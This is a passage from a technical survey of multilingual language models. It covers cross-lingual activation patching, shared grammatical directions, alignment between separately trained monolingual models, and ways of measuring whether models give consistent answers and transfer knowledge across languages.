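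Accuracy rose again in the last tenth of training, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. By then the developers had added translations between languages other than English, which Körner and colleagues think helped. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% at the same point, so the translations may not have caused the rise.

### What the successful patches had changed

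Native speakers of English, Russian and Chinese then labelled the patched outputs, and agreed fairly well on the examples that all three labelled. Partly right outputs, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt", were more common than completely wrong ones.

Some of the apparent gains came from matching the dataset's choice between two valid meanings, not from better translation. The French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". The unpatched model wrote "avocado", while the patched one wrote "attorney", the dataset's answer. Most other languages use different words for the lawyer and the fruit, so averaging over many of them keeps only one meaning. Patching also stopped the model from copying words that look the same in both languages. For example, it changed the model's translation of the French "tour" from "tour" to "tower".

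These changes raise the accuracy score without showing that the model translates better, and they may account for part of the improvement Dumas and colleagues found. They are consistent with shared concepts and arguably support the idea, since the lawyer meaning can dominate the average only if several languages represent it in a similar way.

The patched model almost never got some rare words right, and for the rarest words from French and Spanish, patching caused more errors than it fixed. Another limitation is that all the concepts were nouns. Körner and colleagues found supporting results when they patched translations into English in two larger models. Apertus 8B, which covers a very wide range of languages, already responded to the averaged vectors at its first public snapshot, after 210 billion tokens of training. In OLMo 2 7B, whose training text was meant to be English, the averaged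 vectors worked less well than the English ones and improved slowly during training.

### Does grammar transfer too?

Every language tested has a word for a concept like "mill", but grammar is harder to move between languages because they mark it differently. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used a method that changes one direction of a hidden state and leaves the rest unchanged.

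Take the sentences "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". Let b be a hidden state from the singular sentence and s the matching one from the plural sentence. The researchers train a direction a, of length 1, so that the replacement

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

makes the model prefer "are" after the singular sentence. If s · a is 2 and b · a is −2, the replacement adds 4a to b and changes nothing at right angles to a. They then take the direction learned from English and apply it to an Italian pair, "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola". If the model switches from "è" to "sono", a direction that the researchers found using only English sentences controls number in Italian.

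The mill experiment patches a vector from one language into another. In this experiment, both hidden states come from the same language, and only the direction comes from the other language. It therefore tests whether the model represents grammatical number along the same direction in both languages.

Boguraev and colleagues applied the method to subject–verb agreement, to the gender of pronouns ("James lied because he") and to embedded questions such as "I know what she saw", where no object can follow the verb. They tested four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters in 15 languages, seven of which appear in all three constructions.

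A trained direction could pass the basic test simply by favouring whichever word the researchers labelled as the target. To check for this, they kept the same sentences and tested whether the direction could also make the model prefer an unrelated word, such as "run" over "dog". They also checked whether a direction for one construction affected the others. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the effect in either control, for all three constructions and in all four models.

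They also tested verbs that hadn't been used in training, such as "has" and "have" in place of "is" and "are". For agreement, transfer again exceeded the controls, but for embedded questions its advantage over unrelated words was usually not significant, partly because only seven languages were available.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, and this trend was significant at every position in every construction. It is stronger evidence than Rahbar's similar trend, which disappeared when a test treated languages, rather than language pairs, as the unit of evidence. Boguraev and colleagues fitted a separate baseline for each training language, test language and model, which partly accounts for the overlap between pairs. But languages with similar grammar also tend to share vocabulary tokens and word origins, so we can't tell from their data which of these matters.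 Shared tokens can't be the whole reason, because directions still transferred between languages with different scripts.

For some languages, directions found in them worked well in other languages, and directions from other languages worked well in them. In mGPT, the one model with public training data, these tended to be languages with grammar close to the group's average. The amount of training text explained little of this tendency for agreement and embedded questions, but correlated with it at 0.72 for pronoun gender. All of these correlations are imprecise because each was calculated from only seven to 13 languages.

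### A change of language or a transfer of content?

When a patch improves a translation, it may have supplied the sentence's content or only indicated which language to write in. *Language Defaults Before Content* separates these effects by changing the donor, the run that the inserted vector comes from.

The researchers looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. It might do well from Hindi into English, for example, and badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, at one layer at a time, and compared four donors:

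- the good run on the same sentence (matched)
- the good run on a different sentence (shuffled)
- the average of all the good runs (mean)
- the average difference between good and bad runs, added to the bad run's own state (difference)

Only the matched donor contains information about the sentence being translated. The table shows the gain in chrF++, a version of the character-overlap score chrF, measured against a human translation into English. It covers six pairs of translation directions, each with a good direction into English and a bad direction into another language.

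| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The patch at layer 16 makes the model write English, but it can't be supplying the content of the sentence, because all four donors produce the same gain. If only the matched donor had been tested, its gain of 28.5 points would have looked like strong evidence of shared meaning.

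Content first matters at layer 17. In pairs where both directions end in the same language, a patch can't change the output language. For these pairs, the matched donor raised the score by 1.8 points at layer 17, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4. The gap between them grew from 0.4 at layer 16 to 4.4 at layer 17. Once the state contains content, the shuffled donor is expected to lower the score because it contains the wrong sentence.

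The contrast was sharper on Belebele questions the model got right in one language and wrong in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

This is better evidence about when the model has chosen an answer than about shared meaning. The answer to a Belebele question is a letter from A to D, and the right letter is the same in every language. By layer 17, the donor state could contain little more than the answer letter, such as "B". The translation result has a similar problem. The patch acts only while the model produces the first token of its translation, so it may supply a good opening word rather than the content of the whole sentence.

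Switches to languages other than English were rarer, and most began later, at layers 22 to 24. The matched donor switched at most 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Two other models showed the same order, although the layers differed.

| Model | Layers | Output switches to English | Content begins to matter | Other target languages settle |
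| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the steps are less distinct. Its output shifts towards English gradually over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already has a small but significant advantage at layer 13.

This is probably compatible with the work on Llama 2, even though a patch at layer 12 was enough there to make the model write Italian. *Language Defaults Before Content* groups English with other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet, because switches to any of them began at about the same layers. Italian probably belongs to that group. If so, the two studies agree that the model first selects something like English or a close relative, and only then the content. The late stage mostly concerns languages with other scripts and pairs of closely related languages.

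The method patches only the last token, one layer at a time, so it can miss information held in other tokens or spread across layers. The low rate of switching from Ukrainian to Russian could mean that the choice between the two languages is stored in the hidden states of other tokens, such as the ones that name the target language in the prompt.

The researchers also tried to cause the switch to English by changing a handful of autoencoder features that fire mainly for particular languages. In Gemma, 76% to 97% of outputs were in English with the matched and mean donors, but changing the features left the rate at its normal 0% to 5%. The features that separate Ukrainian from Russian accounted for more than 90% of the average difference between the two runs, yet changing them did not change the language the model wrote. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues,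 2026) reports a similar gap in three models, where adding a direction that separates two languages changed the next-token scores but gave only limited control over the text the models went on to write. A feature or direction can therefore identify a language reliably without determining which language the model writes, which is a reason for caution about counts of language features.

### Models that never shared any training

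All of these models learned their languages together, in one set of weights. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) instead studied Goldfish, a family of small decoder-only models that each learned one language, with separate vocabularies, weights and training text. They ran FLORES sentences through pairs of these models and compared the models' internal representations using CKA, which measures how closely the similarities between sentences in one model match those in the other.

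Across 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that none was paired with its translation. The English and Swahili models scored 0.82 in the middle layer, compared with 0.24 for shuffled sentences. Five larger monolingual models from different research groups, each with roughly a billion parameters, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

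English text in the other languages' training data could have produced this result, so Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of 5,000 lines from each language. In the nine languages of the main analysis, at most 0.1% of lines were English. In Swahili, about 1.5% were, which makes the Swahili figure a little less certain.

CKA ignores rotation, so a high score leaves open whether one model's vectors can be turned into the other's. Zhou and colleagues tested this directly. For about 4,000 parallel sentences, let the rows of X be the English model's vectors and the rows of Y the German model's. They looked for the rotation W that brings them closest together, minimising

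‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I.

Under this condition, W can rotate or reflect the whole space but can't change the distances between vectors. On new sentences, the rotated vector was closest to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, averaged over all the language pairs. Without the rotation, this happened 0.2% of the time, about what guessing would give. More flexible mappings came closer to Y on average but matched fewer sentences. Because a rotation can't change how the sentences are arranged relative to each other, their arrangement must already have been much the same in both models.

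### Carrying a fact from one model to another

Zhou and colleagues then used the rotation for patching. They gave the English and German models prompts about the capitals of different countries. They replaced the German model's hidden state at the country's name with the rotated English one, from a chosen layer to the last. If the English prompt was about France and the German one about Japan, the German model should then lean towards "Paris".

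The donor's capital became more likely in 85% of cases when moving from English into German, and in 66% to 85% of cases across five target languages. Vectors from the target model itself, which set an approximate upper limit, made it more likely in 76% to 98% of cases. Random vectors with the same average and spread did so in about 50% of cases, and unrotated English vectors did so in fewer.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction, but their score counts any rise in the probability of the donor's capital as a success. If the probability of "Paris" went from 0.1% to 0.2% while "Tokio" stayed at 60%, the German model's top prediction would still be "Tokio", but the patch would count as a success. They also used the results to pick the starting layer for each target language, which favours the method. With a fixed starting layer, English into German scored 80% instead of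 85%.

They repeated the fixed-layer test with other kinds of fact, using the same rotation. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, for the four relations with the most examples.

| Fact | German model's own vector | Rotated English vector | Random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country and its capital | 98 | 80 | 49 |
| City and its country | 96 | 75 | 43 |
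| Country and its continent | 88 | 53 | 5 |
| Landmark and its city | 77 | 61 | 39 |

The rotated vectors beat random ones every time, and also on three smaller sets, though less conclusively. The last column shows that 50% is a poor estimate of chance. A random vector made the right continent more likely in only 5% of cases, so the 53% for continents is well above chance.

The experiment lacks the control that mattered most in the layer map, a vector from the wrong example. Unlike a random vector, a rotated English vector for Brazil resembles a country, so putting it in place of Japan might make the German model less sure of "Tokio" and raise the probability of several other capitals, including Paris. If so, part of the 80% would come from replacing Japan with any other country, not from France specifically. Zhou and colleagues found that the rotation carries something specific enough to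 work across several kinds of fact, but a test with the wrong country would show how much of the effect depends on which country is used.

Results also conflict on whether the rotation is necessary. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports that activations copied between Goldfish models without a fitted mapping steer predictions in sensible directions. Zhou and colleagues found that unrotated vectors did worse than random ones. The second result is easier to explain, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates.

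### Alignable is not the same as shared

The English and German Goldfish models share no weights, so they can't process the two languages with the same parts. Their CKA is still 0.78, higher than the 0.63 that Holmström and colleagues measured between languages inside Qwen3-8B, although the two studies used different layers and methods. A high CKA between two languages in a multilingual model is therefore no evidence that the model processes them with common parts, because it would also be expected if the model had learned each language separately and stored them in different parts.

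The same goes for any test that first fits a mapping between the languages. A rotation of 768-dimensional vectors has 294,528 free parameters, and Zhou and colleagues set them using translations. The fitted rotation therefore contains information that neither model had about which German vector goes with which English one. If such a mapping works inside a multilingual model, that shows the two languages can be aligned, which was already likely.

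Doshi and colleagues drew this distinction with artificial languages, and the monolingual models show that it matters for natural language too. Nearest-neighbour scores such as MEXA reflect it because they compare vectors without rotating them first. Without rotation, two Goldfish models would score close to zero on MEXA, but their CKA would be just as high as with rotation.

Concept patching also passes this test. The Spanish and Polish vectors for "mill" go into the Estonian prompt with no mapping, and the rest of the model uses them to write French. The grammar experiment passes too, because the English direction works in Italian unchanged. In separately trained models, the equivalent step does worse than chance without a rotation. A multilingual model trained on its languages together learns a common set of coordinates, at least for frequent nouns and some points of grammar.

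Zhou and colleagues suggest that multilingual models get part of this similarity from the structure of language and the world it describes, and the rest from joint training. That seems right, and it means that shuffled sentences are too low a baseline for CKA inside a multilingual model. The similarity between two separately trained models would be a better baseline. It will probably rise as models improve, because the similarity between Goldfish models grew steadily as their training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Nobody has measured this similarity for monolingual models much larger than a billion parameters, partly because larger models sold as monolingual have usually been trained on some text in other languages.

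## Does the model give the same answer in every language?

Activation patching, like every test of hidden states or features, requires the model's weights, which the companies behind the most capable chatbots don't release. Outsiders can still ask these models the same question in English and Swahili and compare the replies. This directly tests whether a model behaves the same way in both languages, but not whether it uses the same mechanism.

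### What counts as the same answer

Cross-lingual consistency is the rate at which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Papers differ over whether a shared wrong answer counts. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and Swahili, getting 50 right in both languages, 20 right in only one, and 30 wrong in both. On 12 of those 30, it gives the same wrong answer in both languages. Counting every match gives 62%. Some papers instead use a Jaccard index, which excludes shared mistakes by dividing the number of questions right in both languages by the number right in at least one. That gives 50/70, or 71%.

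Closed models add further problems. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) compares models on medical exam questions in English and Spanish, but it uses a different version of one model, Laya, for each language, so a mismatch in Laya's answers could come from the version rather than the language. Models also refuse to answer some questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models to vote yes or no on political proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and the study leaves refusals out of its consistency figures.

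### How much agreement is chance?

A model can give matching answers simply because it is accurate in both languages. To correct for this, suppose it answers four-option questions with 60% accuracy in each language, and its errors in the two languages are independent. It is then right in both on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions and wrong in both on 16%. If its wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, they match a third of the time. The expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or 41%. For k options and accuracies a₁ and a₂,

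expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1),

corrected = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the model's answers agree on 70% of the questions, the corrected figure is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.49, about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the same rescaling to compare tests with different formats. For a model that is 95% accurate in both languages, 95% agreement also gives a corrected figure of only about 0.5.

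Cohen's kappa, which the rheumatology study reports, has the same form but calculates expected agreement from how often the model picks each option. If it picks all four equally often, the expected agreement is 25% whatever its accuracy, and the same 70% becomes 0.60. Agreement that accuracy alone would produce therefore raises kappa. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two languages. The paper applies it only to whether each answer was right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

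On political questions with no correct answer, a baseline computed from the yes rates makes sense. The table gives this baseline for five of the eight models. "Expected" is how often the answers in all four languages would agree if the model kept its yes rate in each language but answered independently in each.

| Model | All four languages agree | Expected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
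| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 13% | 0.98 |
| Claude | 93.8% | 13% | 0.93 |
| Qwen | 83.3% | 12% | 0.81 |
| Grok | 83.3% | 61% | 0.57 |
| Llama | 58.3% | 20% | 0.48 |

Qwen and Grok have the same raw score, but Grok voted no at least 83% of the time in every language, which accounts for most of its agreement. Closed models can evidently be very consistent, but the percentages fit a sample of only about 48 votes, in which case GPT-5.4's 97.9% would reflect a single disagreement.

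Even the corrected figure can be too high, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the four-option questions are easy, with 90% accuracy in both languages, and half are hard, with 30%. Average accuracy is still 60%. If the answers to each question are independent across languages, they agree on 81% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. The corrected figure is then 0.20, although nothing in the example connects the two languages. A wrong option that is popular in both languages has a similar effect. The agreement between two unrelated models, one answering in English and the other in Swahili, would be a better baseline, for the same reason that separately trained models are a better baseline for CKA.

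Unequal accuracy has the opposite effect. A model that is 90% accurate in English and 60% accurate in Swahili can give the same answer in both languages on at most 70% of the questions, and its corrected score can't exceed 0.33. A low score for Swahili may just mean that the model is less accurate in Swahili, so researchers should publish both accuracies beside the score.

### Comparing whole rankings

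Two languages may share a top answer but differ on everything below it, or miss a match by a hair. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed RankC to capture this. For a prompt such as "Steve Jobs worked for", the model scores a fixed list of candidates, including Apple, Nintendo and the BBC. Let P@j be the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. With N candidates,

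RankC = Σ wⱼ P@j, where wⱼ = e^(N−j) / Σₖ e^(N−k),

averaged over all the questions. The weights fall quickly, so the top of the list matters most.

In their example, the model must name the original language of *The Godfather*. When prompted in English, it ranks Italian first, then English, then Russian. When prompted in Spanish, it ranks Italian first, then Russian, then English. The top candidate matches (P@1 = 1), one of the top two matches (P@2 = 1/2), and the top three contain the same languages (P@3 = 1). Weighting these values by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a score of 0.88. The method needs the probability of each candidate, so it isn't strictly an input–output test, and it can be used on a closed model only if the owner reveals those probabilities.

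RankC's chance level depends on the number of candidates. Two random orderings score on average about 16% with ten candidates, about 31% with five, and about 38% with four. Qi and colleagues treat about 63% as high consistency, reasoning that a model that always gives the same top answer in both languages must score at least that much with ten candidates. The true minimum is nearer 79%, because two lists with the same first entry also overlap at every later step.

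Average consistency in 2023 was low, at 32% for the encoder XLM-R and for mT5, and 25% for BLOOM-3B, which is barely above chance. Between the 560-million and 3-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM, accuracy rose by five points and consistency by two. Consistency was higher between languages that shared more word pieces in the model's token list, and this mattered more than whether the languages were related. When asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3B ranked London first in Russian and Moscow first in Ukrainian. The languages are closely related, but the two prompts shared few word pieces.

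Newer models do better, although some of the apparent improvement comes from easier test formats. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured RankC between English and other languages for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B. They used factual prompts with about ten candidates (BMLAMA), exam questions with four options (MMMLU) and commonsense questions with five (XCSQA). The corrected figures rescale each score by where it falls between the chance level above and 1.

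| Model | Facts, raw | Facts, corrected | Exams, raw | Exams, corrected | Commonsense, raw | Commonsense, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 39.0% | 0.28 | 66.4% | 0.46 | 60.3% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.2% | 0.23 | 65.3% | 0.44 | 58.4% | 0.40 |
| Aya | 41.9% | 0.31 | 66.6% | 0.46 | 62.6% | 0.46 |

Qwen2.5's raw consistency score is 27 points higher on exams than on facts. The correction removes about a third of that gap. The rest may partly reflect a preference for certain letters, since the exam candidates are A, B, C and D, and a model that tends to choose "B" in every language will get a high consistency score.

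The same study also shows that training can raise a consistency score without making the model more consistent in general. One method trains a model to rank the candidates in the same order in every language. It raised RankC on factual prompts by 13 to 20 points when the models trained on similar prompts in all the languages, but training on factual prompts barely changed consistency on the exams. Training on commonsense questions helped a little more, raising consistency on the exams by 4 to 7 points, probably because both use lettered options.

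### Separating consistency from accuracy

Free-form answers have no fixed options, so the formula for chance agreement doesn't apply. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) separate consistency from accuracy another way in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. They tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast on factual questions in 13 languages. Some prompts asked for a direct answer, and others told the model to think in a different language first.

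They sort each pair of answers by whether both are right, one is right or neither is. They then measure how often the answers in each group match under the direct prompt, and weight those rates by each group's share of pairs under the new prompt. This predicts how consistent the answers would be under the new prompt if only accuracy had changed.

For example, suppose that answers in two languages always match when both are right, never match when only one is, and match 30% of the time when both are wrong. If the direct prompt gets both answers right for 40% of pairs and both wrong for 30%, its consistency is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 49%. If the new prompt gets both right for 55% and both wrong for 20%, its predicted consistency is 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 61%. An observed consistency of 67% would be 6 points higher than the change in accuracy explains.

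Diskind and colleagues' best-documented gain is also about 6 points, which came from having the model answer in several languages and combining the results. Letting the model choose one language to think in gave 4.3 points. They call these gains intrinsic, but the gains don't necessarily show that the model shares more between languages. If it thinks in English whatever the language of the question, its answers should match more often even if its Swahili and English knowledge remain separate.

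A model has to judge whether answers such as "Buddhism" and "Ubuddha" match. Diskind and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test, and found no problems when they checked 100 of its judgements by hand. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and the rate could be higher in a particular language.

### Do translation failures explain inconsistent answers?

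Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether models give inconsistent factual answers across languages because they fail to translate names. To answer a question about France's capital in Japanese, for example, a model has to recognise the Japanese name for France and write the Japanese name for Paris. If it can't translate one of these names, it may fail even though it knows the fact in English.

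One study tested 12 models on completing 2,619 facts in 17 languages, for example by naming the capital of a country. It also tested how well the models translated each fact's subject (France) and object (Paris) between every pair of languages. Across the 136 pairs, consistency, measured with the Jaccard index, had a correlation above 0.7 with subject translation and above 0.5 with object translation in every model. These correlations have the usual weaknesses of language-level evidence.

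The fact-by-fact comparison is more useful, and it counts against a simple version of the explanation. Liu and colleagues call a fact aligned if the model can translate its subject or its object in at least one direction. In the table, "aligned" and "right in both" are shares of all combinations of a fact and a language pair. The last two columns show the Jaccard scores for the ordinary prompt and for a prompt that adds the English name in brackets after the subject.

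| Model | Aligned | Right in both | Consistency | With English name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | over 99% | 64% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 60% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 52% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Gemma and Llama fail to give the right answer in both languages in 36% and 40% of cases, respectively, but complete translation failure accounts for only about 1% of those failures. The share is at most 15% for OLMo 2 13B, whose training text was mostly English. Nearly all facts are aligned in the multilingual models, so the paper's emphasis on more than 99% of their consistent facts being aligned is weaker evidence that translation matters than its finding that fewer than 10% of non-aligned facts are consistent. However, the larger models have few non-aligned facts.

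The criterion is very lenient. A model passes even if it can translate "Paris" from Japanese into English but not from English into Japanese, which it must do to answer in Japanese. Partial failures like this could explain many more of the inconsistent answers.

Adding the English name is an intervention, and it raised consistency in all 12 models, so failing to recognise the subject is part of the problem. But it closed less than a third of the gap to perfect consistency in every model. The rest must come from retrieving the fact or writing the answer. For example, Lu and colleagues sometimes saw the correct English answer form inside a model that then wrote the wrong word.

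### Mixing languages within one question

A model can be accurate in English and in Swahili without connecting the two, but it has to connect them to compare an English sentence with a Swahili one. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*. They filled logical templates with nouns to make pairs of sentences, then asked the model whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They machine-translated every sentence into Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili, so the two sentences could be in any combination of these languages and English, with 1,000 examples of each combination.

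Abdaljalil and colleagues report that, surprisingly, mixing languages didn't lower scores and sometimes raised them. Gemma 7B scored 17.0% with both sentences in English and 32.9% with the second in Hindi. Mistral 7B scored 28.2% with both sentences in Arabic and 36.4% with the second in English.

Guessing among three equally common labels gives 33%, so Gemma's gain takes it from far below chance to about chance. A score of 17% on 1,000 questions is too low to be bad luck. The cause must be systematic, perhaps a strong preference for one label or replies that the exact-match scoring rejects. Llama 3 and Qwen3 stayed near 30% in nearly every combination. They weren't doing the task in any language, so mixing languages couldn't make them worse.

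Only Fanar 9B did well enough to test the question. It scored 65.1% in English, between 49% and 67% on mixed pairs of English, Arabic, German and French, and between 41% and 54% on pairs that included Hindi or Swahili. It can connect sentences across languages, though less well with Hindi and Swahili.

Poor translations could also explain some of that difference. Abdaljalil and colleagues compared LaBSE embeddings of the English sentences and their translations, and found average cosines of 0.81 to 0.91. This check can't rule out bad translations, because the templates depend on words like "all" and "some", and swapping one for the other would change the logic while barely changing the topic. Having a native speaker read a few dozen sentences per language would give better evidence.

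### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Most consistency tests change the language of the question, and the model usually reasons and replies in that same language. Li and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately, for example by pairing an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning. In one dilemma, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend without a paternity test. A model judged the parents to be in the wrong in English but sided with them in Chinese. The mixed conditions can show which of the two language changes caused the switch.

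The language of the reasoning changed the share of harsh verdicts about twice as much as the language of the dilemma did, both for 847 English dilemmas from Reddit and for 1,048 Chinese ones (6.9 versus 3.3 percentage points in the Chinese set). The result also held when the researchers replaced their translations with ones from Google Translate, so a quirk of one translator is unlikely to explain it.

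Counting individual verdicts gives a different result from comparing averages. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the dilemma flipped about as many verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning. On the Chinese ones, four of the nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, flipped more often when the dilemma changed language than when the reasoning did. This is probably because changing the dilemma's language shifts verdicts in both directions, so many changes cancel out in the average, while reasoning in Chinese mostly makes verdicts more lenient. A test that compares only average verdicts would miss much of the inconsistency.

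The highest flip rate across the two sets ranged from 16% to 37% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these dilemmas are close calls, and rewording them in the same language might flip the verdicts too. Testing an English paraphrase of each dilemma would show how many flips are due to the change of language.

The design is harder to use on closed models because outsiders can't force them to reason in a given language. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini didn't reason in Chinese when instructed to, so Li and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Some of the models continued to reason in Chinese when told to use English.

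### Comparing probabilities

A researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the same text in different languages, instead of comparing its answers. Adding up −log₂ of the probability of each token gives the text's total surprisal in bits. A lower total means the model predicts the text better. Most papers divide the total by the text's length, and the unit of length can determine which language looks best. In this invented example, a sentence and its translation have the same total.

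| | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total surprisal | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Length | 16 tokens, 80 characters, 80 bytes | 20 tokens, 25 characters, 75 bytes |
| Bits per token | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| Bits per character | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| Bits per byte | 1.25 | 1.33 |

The model looks better at Chinese per token, much worse per character and slightly worse per byte.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tests how much this matters using 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of each other, so no language had an advantage in content. Bits per byte had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the number of bytes the text takes up in each language, and the per-token scores had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the number of tokens, so ranking languages by these scores mostly reflects how computers store and split the text.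 The total for the whole sentence had no significant correlation with any of the lengths. However, the study covered only ten languages, so the total's correlation of −0.38 with the number of characters could still be a real effect.

The same problem appears in BLOOM, a multilingual model. BLOOM was trained on little Russian, but Russian ranked best per token among Arabic, English, Russian and Chinese, because the model's tokeniser breaks Russian into many small pieces and the later ones are easy to guess. The whole-sentence total ranked the four languages in order of their share of the training text. Rankings by this total are unstable for small samples and settle at around 500 sentences.

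The whole-sentence total assumes that a sentence and its translation contain the same amount of information, which linguists dispute. It also measures how well a model predicts each language, so equal totals are evidence of equal performance but don't show that the model connects the two languages. Two separate models, one for each language, could have equal totals if they were equally skilled. The total also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used on many closed models.

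The choice of unit affects RankC too. For decoder-only models, the 2023 version scores each candidate by the average log-probability per token of the completed sentence. A name that the tokeniser splits into many predictable pieces gets a better average than a short one, and the tokeniser splits names differently in each language. The same candidates could therefore rank differently in two languages because of spelling.

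### When agreement is the wrong goal

BLOOM-3B gave the same wrong completion to one prompt in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, and Qi and colleagues took this as a sign of shared knowledge. It may be, but a broken model can also give the same wrong answer across languages. In the 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, a method that adjusts hidden states raised Aya's consistency score (RankC) on the exams by 26.5 points, which would be the best result in the study if judged by consistency alone. But Aya's accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing, and the model had started to choose nearly the same letter every time.

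A faulty translation can make a consistent model look inconsistent, because the model may correctly answer the question it received. Consistency scores will therefore be too low for languages with poor test translations, such as Jinghpaw in FLORES. Asking bilingual speakers to answer both versions would give a realistic maximum score, since a model shouldn't be expected to answer more consistently than they do.

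Some questions should have different answers in different languages. For example, a reader in Japan and one in the United States need different advice about tipping in restaurants. GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about local customs and facts, has 125 questions for each pairing of English with another language. The correct answers differ on 100 of them for English and Chinese, and on 60 for English and Swahili. A model that always gave the same answer in English and Chinese could be right in both languages on at most 25 questions.

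Researchers have the same dispute about medical questions. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes some who treat any departure from the English answer as an error and a danger to patients, and others who want answers adapted to the reader's circumstances. Each view can be right for some questions. The safe dose of a drug shouldn't depend on the language of the question, but the emergency number depends on the country.

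Training for consistency hasn't erased local answers so far. After Qi and colleagues trained models to rank candidate answers the same way across languages, accuracy on GeoMLAMA rose in some cases and fell in others, by a few points at most. On open-ended questions about daily life, the largest drop was 4.3 points, for Gemma 3 in languages other than English. But the method raised consistency on these questions much less than on the kind used in training, so a stronger method might do more harm to local answers.

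The open-ended questions left out the name of the country, so the model had to infer it from the language. But language doesn't reliably indicate the country, since someone in Tokyo may ask in English, and a question in Spanish could come from Mexico or Spain. Naming the country would remove this ambiguity. "Should I tip in a restaurant in Japan?" has the same correct answer in every language, so if the model's answers disagree, at least one is wrong. Without the country, the question tests which country the model assumes the user is in.

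## Does what a model learns in one language reach the others?

A model that answers "Buddhism" in English and "Ubuddha" in Swahili when asked about religion in Thailand may have learned the fact separately from text in each language. This counts as a success in consistency scores and in any test that uses famous facts. Cross-lingual transfer is narrower than consistency because the model must use in one language what it learned in another. To measure transfer, researchers need to know which language the model learned a fact from. They can ask about facts that people have written about mainly in one language, or they can control the training text.

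### Facts documented in one language

To build *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) sampled Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of the 12 languages they studied. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who has an article only in the German Wikipedia. A Gemini model wrote questions from the sampled articles, and people checked the questions and their translations, which produced 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

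The overall score is the share of cases in which a model is right both in the source language, where the article exists, and in the language of the question. The transfer score is the same share, counting only the questions the model got right in the source language. The published averages appear to include the source language as one of the 12, where the transfer score is 100% by definition. The last column below excludes the source language.

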